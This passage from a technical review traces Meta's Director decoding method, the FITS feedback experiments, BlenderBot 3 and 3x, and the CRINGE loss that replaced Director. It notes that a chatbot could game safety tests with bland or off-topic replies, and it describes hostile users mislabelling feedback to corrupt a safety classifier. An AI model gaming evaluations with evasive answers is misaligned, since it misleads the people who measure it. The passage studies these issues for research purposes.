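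Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found an error in the other direction. After strong measures against toxicity, people often disagreed with Perspective's high toxicity scores. On average, though, people and Perspective agreed on which methods were less toxic. This gives some reason to trust a classifier's ranking of methods more than its percentages. But Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, warn that different classifiers can rank the same systems differently, and they average three classifiers to reduce the risk. They retested twelve systems that control sentiment, topic or keywords, not including Director, and most results were worse than the original papers had reported.

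### Whether the safe replies are bland

A chatbot could pass the safety test by answering every insult with "I'm sorry you feel that way", and generation F1 is only a weak safeguard against this. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), a report on the competition that produced the dataset, says its organizers scored an F1 of 0.205 on the validation data by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words. This was higher than any competitor's model scored, and the organizers took it as a reason to reconsider the measure. Director's highest F1 on the same data was 0.173.

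Another problem is that Arora and colleagues measured F1 on friendly chats, where a toxicity classifier has little to correct, rather than on replies to toxic comments. They also used the same ConvAI2 validation data to choose their settings, because the test data were not public. A steady F1 of about 0.16 may show that the models can still hold an ordinary conversation, but it provides little evidence of how they respond to abuse.

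Arora and colleagues concede that Director's safe replies can be generic or off topic, and suggest that this may be a good way to respond to abuse. It often is. For example, Director's reply to an angry message about unwanted edits was an apology saying it had only been trying to help, while the baseline's reply contained swearing. But when a comment complained about a Wikipedia administrator called Nancy, Director replied with a question about what had happened to Nancy Pelosi, the American politician. Changing the subject is also an easy way to avoid contradictions. In an example from Adolphs and colleagues, Director's reply in a conversation about a traffic jam is a question about what the other person likes to do in their free time.

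*Click* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tested Director on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, generating 25 replies to each prompt. The chance that at least one reply was toxic was 0.164, compared with 0.450 for a BlenderBot fine-tuned only on non-toxic replies. But Director's replies to the same prompt were less varied. Their score for distinct two-word sequences, adjusted for length, was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the fine-tuned model.

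Replies can be less varied without being less relevant. Zheng and colleagues also asked people to compare Director's replies with those of their own method, Click, which had a variety score of 0.49. The raters found Click's reply more relevant and natural in 21% of comparisons, and Director's in another 21%.

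## Director in the BlenderBot chatbots, and the loss that replaced it

The original experiments trained Director on fixed collections of labelled text and evaluated it mostly with classifiers. In August 2022, Meta researchers tried a noisier source of labels, the reactions of people talking to a chatbot.

### Learning from users' feedback

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot with internet access and collected 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. Crowdworkers then attempted these tasks in conversation with a chatbot. They gave binary feedback on every reply, marking it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. When a reply was unsatisfactory, they identified the problem, then supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote a better reply. The chatbot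 continued from the corrected version, so one bad reply did not ruin the conversation. The resulting dataset, FITS, contains about 22,000 conversations.

Director can use both kinds of feedback. Module feedback provides corrections, which the language-model head can be trained to imitate. Replies marked as good or bad can train the classifier head, even when the bad ones come without a correction.

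Xu, Ung and colleagues tested this on two Meta chatbots that search the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about three billion weights. BlenderBot 2 composes its reply directly from the search results, while SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information and then replies. Crowdworkers judged each reply as they talked to the chatbot, then rated the whole conversation out of five.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: rating |
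|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Binary, with reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Binary, with Director | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Module | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Module and binary, with Director | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

With binary feedback alone, Director beat reranking by less than two points on each chatbot. The researchers report significance tests only against the original chatbots, so a lead this small could be due to chance.

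Adding module feedback helped much more. With BlenderBot 2, module feedback alone added 8.8 points and Director with binary feedback added 4.6. Together they added 13.8, which suggests they fixed different faults. With SeeKeR, the separate gains were 7.4 and 6.2 points and the joint gain was 9.8, so the improvements overlapped. In BlenderBot 2, the extra benefit of Director came almost entirely from better use of search results. Complaints about how the chatbot used those results fell from 20.8% of replies with module feedback alone to 16.1% with both. Complaints about search queries stayed at 8.4%, as expected, since a separate model writes BlenderBot 2's queries.

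It is less clear that the combination needs Director, because the human evaluation did not include module feedback with reranking. The nearest comparison is a chatbot trained on corrected replies and then reranked, for which the researchers report only generation F1. Director with both kinds of feedback scored higher in five of six comparisons, but with BlenderBot 2 on unfamiliar tasks it scored 16.0 and the reranked chatbot scored 18.0.

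Binary feedback alone did not raise the overall ratings either. With Director, they fell from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR, even though more of the replies were good. This may be because users had been repairing the conversations, so a few more good replies made little difference to how a conversation ended.

The classifier also had less influence on generation than in the toxicity experiments, where the best mixing weight was 5. The commands on Xu, Ung and colleagues' project page set this weight to 0.35 for BlenderBot 2 and 1 for SeeKeR. A user can dislike a reply for many reasons, so a classifier trained on such a vague signal should probably have less influence than one trained to spot insults.

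### Whether BlenderBot 3 used Director

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, in the same month and opened a public demo to adults in the United States. Meta's two accounts of the model conflict on whether it used Director. In the launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI wrote that its approach "uses a new learning algorithm called Director". The technical report, also titled *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), describes the released version as using module feedback "but not yet DIRECTOR".

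The technical report is a better guide than the launch post. It is explicit about the released version, and it says Director was expected to be used in the next one. Xu, Ung and colleagues likewise list the 175-billion-weight model as trained on module feedback, with no mention of Director. Crowdworkers judged 64.8% of its replies good on the FITS tasks, more than for any of the smaller chatbots. The launch post seems to have conflated the research programme with the product, so the demo's record is not evidence for or against Director.

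The demo used an older safety system, close to the one in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. A separate safety classifier read each reply in the context of the conversation, and a keyword list caught words the classifier might miss. If either flagged the reply, the chatbot changed the subject. The system checked users' messages in the same way, and it had canned replies for subjects such as self-harm and covid. BlenderBot 2 had instead learned safe behaviour during training. Shuster, Xu and colleagues went back to a separate classifier because their evaluations indicated that it was safer and kept the chatbot engaging.

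A few days after the launch, Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. But most people don't flag anything. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported that crowdworkers who read a sample of messages from the demo's first months judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the flagged rate. In conversations with hostile users, the figure was 2.4%.

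Hostile users are a problem for any method that learns from feedback, including Director, because they can label insults as good replies. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated this by training a safety classifier on data in which half of the users gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Its error rate was 31%, against 4% when all users were honest. The best remedy compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data. It discarded everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, then any remaining suspicious labels. This cut the error rate to 12%. But when hostile users wrote only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe, the remedy raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

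### The CRINGE loss

In November 2022, Shuster, Sukhbaatar and Weston, three of Director's four authors, joined Adolphs and colleagues in proposing the CRINGE loss, a simpler way to use negative examples. They saw Director's extra head as a drawback because adding it means changing the model's architecture, whereas the CRINGE loss changes only the training.

It adapts Jiang and colleagues' comparison between bad and right words to examples that come without a right word, by taking a substitute from the model's own predictions. For each word in a negative example, the training program finds the model's highest-scoring words for that position, leaving out the bad word itself. Adolphs and colleagues used the top five. The program then draws one of these at random, favouring the more probable ones, and computes

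L_CRINGE = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad and s_alt are the language-model head's raw scores for the bad word and the alternative. If the bad word scores 4 and the alternative 2, the loss is about 2.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 0.13. Training lowers the first score and raises the second until the bad word is well below the alternative, and then the pressure fades. Positive examples keep the usual loss, and a weight α sets how much the negative ones count.

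Because the CRINGE loss acts directly on only two raw scores, it doesn't promote irrelevant words as unlikelihood training can. But the word it promotes may be no better than the one it penalizes. If the bad reply is "You are a moron" and the model's next choice after "moron" is "idiot", training may make "idiot" more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. Like the unlikelihood penalty, the loss penalizes harmless words such as "You" and "are", so training on positive examples has to keep those words likely.

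A model trained with CRINGE generates text like any other language model, with no classifier to run or store. However, developers have to retrain the model to change the strength of CRINGE, whereas they can change Director's mixing weight during generation, from one reply to the next.

Adolphs and colleagues also trained the model further on its own output. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. Their experiments used up to two rounds.

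### How CRINGE compared with Director

For the retest, Adolphs and colleagues used the same 400-million-weight BlenderBot and the same evaluation classifiers as the Director experiments. They retrained Director and added unlikelihood training to the comparison. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies on the test data, along with a separate toxicity check by the Perspective API.

| Method | Safety: original classifier | Safety: Perspective API | Contradiction |
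|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| Sigmoid-only | 94.7 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Director | 95.2 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| Director shared | 94.4 | – | 92.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 |

One round of CRINGE did about as well as Director. Director's safety score was 90.3 in the original experiments and 95.2 here, so differences in training and tuning between the two studies changed it by far more than the 0.7 points that separate the two methods. Even unlikelihood training, the oldest of these methods, did much better on safety than the reranker and PACER, which had scored about 75 and 73.

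Repeated CRINGE scored 99.9%, but on safety the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the training data for the second round, so that score may be inflated. Perspective, which was not used in training, scored repeated CRINGE and Director almost equally on the test prompts, though repeated CRINGE led by 99.6% to 97.7% on the validation prompts. The second round probably made the chatbot somewhat safer than the first round did, since Perspective's score also rose, but not clearly safer than Director. There was no such outside check for contradictions.

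The researchers also retrained BlenderBot 2 on FITS and measured generation F1 across the three evaluation sets. Director averaged 16.8, unlikelihood 17.5 and both forms of CRINGE 17.8, compared with 14.9 for the original chatbot. Unlikelihood, a method from 2019, thus overtook ordinary Director. But the differences are small, F1 is a rough measure, and no one rated the replies.

### Director with two extra parameters

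The most revealing row in the table is "Director shared", a version that Adolphs and colleagues made by removing almost all of the second head. Its classifier reuses the language-model head's raw scores:

P_class(v) = σ(a·s_v + b)

where s_v is the raw score of word v. The only additions to the original model are the two numbers a and b.

The shared version scored 94.4 on safety, less than a point below the full version. It was 2.2 points worse on contradictions but had a higher F1 there, 18.4 against 17.4. Its average F1 on FITS was 17.5, compared with 16.8 for ordinary Director.

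If a in the formula is positive, as one would expect, any word with a higher raw score also gets a higher value from the classifier. Multiplying the two heads' outputs then can't change which word ranks first. It can only widen the gaps between words, which may change the outcome of beam search. Most of the benefit must therefore come from training, when the classification loss directly lowers the raw scores of bad words. In this respect, Director shared is closer to unlikelihood training and CRINGE than to FUDGE.

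The sigmoid-only model also suggests that a full second head is not necessary for good results on these tasks, though a second head may still help with contradictions. The model has a single output layer that gives each word an independent score between 0 and 1, and training pushes the scores of bad words towards 0. It scored 94.7 on safety. The original frozen-core experiment is further evidence, because Director kept its second head but lost most of its lead over the reranker on toxicity. Of these designs, only the second head can leave the original language model unchanged.

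### BlenderBot 3x

The next BlenderBot, BlenderBot 3x, was released in June 2023 and used CRINGE. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained it on conversations from the public demo, and their main experiments used about 228,000 conversations from the demo's first three months. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages, and their ratings were not very reliable. Crowdworkers rated as good 53% of the replies that users had marked nonsensical and 46% of those marked inappropriate.

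The researchers therefore trained a classifier on crowdworkers' judgements, users' ratings and existing safety datasets, and used it to label the chatbot's messages as good or bad. BlenderBot 3x learned from the good messages with the usual loss and from the bad ones with CRINGE. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The test used 213 conversations whose contexts were considered safe, so it gives little evidence of how the chatbot behaves when provoked. In the live demo, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3.

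BlenderBot 3x also had a large amount of new data, so this improvement doesn't measure the effect of CRINGE alone. Xu, Ju and colleagues separated the two in experiments with a three-billion-parameter model. Their classifier rated 83.3% of the original model's replies as good. Training only on the demo's good messages, with the ordinary loss, raised this to 90.3%, and adding the bad messages with CRINGE raised it to 90.4%. Generation F1 did improve, from 16.64 to 17.48, but nearly all of the first-round gain in the classifier's figure came from good examples. A second round raised that figure to 94.5%.

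Negative examples were even less useful for safety when the model was not taught what to say instead. The researchers added the chatbot's unsafe replies to the training data as CRINGE examples, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%. Replies also became incoherent, and the share that the quality classifier judged good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The researchers had more success when they taught the model to refuse politely and name the sensitive topic, and used CRINGE to stop it from refusing in harmless conversations. This version gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, without lowering the share of replies judged good. The same classifier picked out the unsafe training examples and measured the safety of the replies.

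The experiments in the BlenderBot 3x paper compare CRINGE with the standard loss and do not include Director. The paper cites Adolphs and colleagues' results as evidence that CRINGE outperforms the alternatives. The case for replacing Director therefore depends on the earlier retest, in which one round of CRINGE performed about as well as Director and was simpler to use.

### Later use

Director's code is part of ParlAI, Meta's software for dialogue research. The repository's owner archived it on 3 November 2023, according to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page on GitHub. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but Meta no longer maintains it there.

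Searches for research from 2025 and 2026 found no work that uses or tests Director, though they could have missed a paper that includes it only as a baseline. Similar designs still appear, such as the recommendation system in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), which generates codes and scores each candidate with a small head attached to a pretrained generator. The head takes the generator's internal features as input, learns from positive and negative feedback, and guides beam search. It is trained so that it doesn't interfere with the generator, much like the version of Director with a frozen core.
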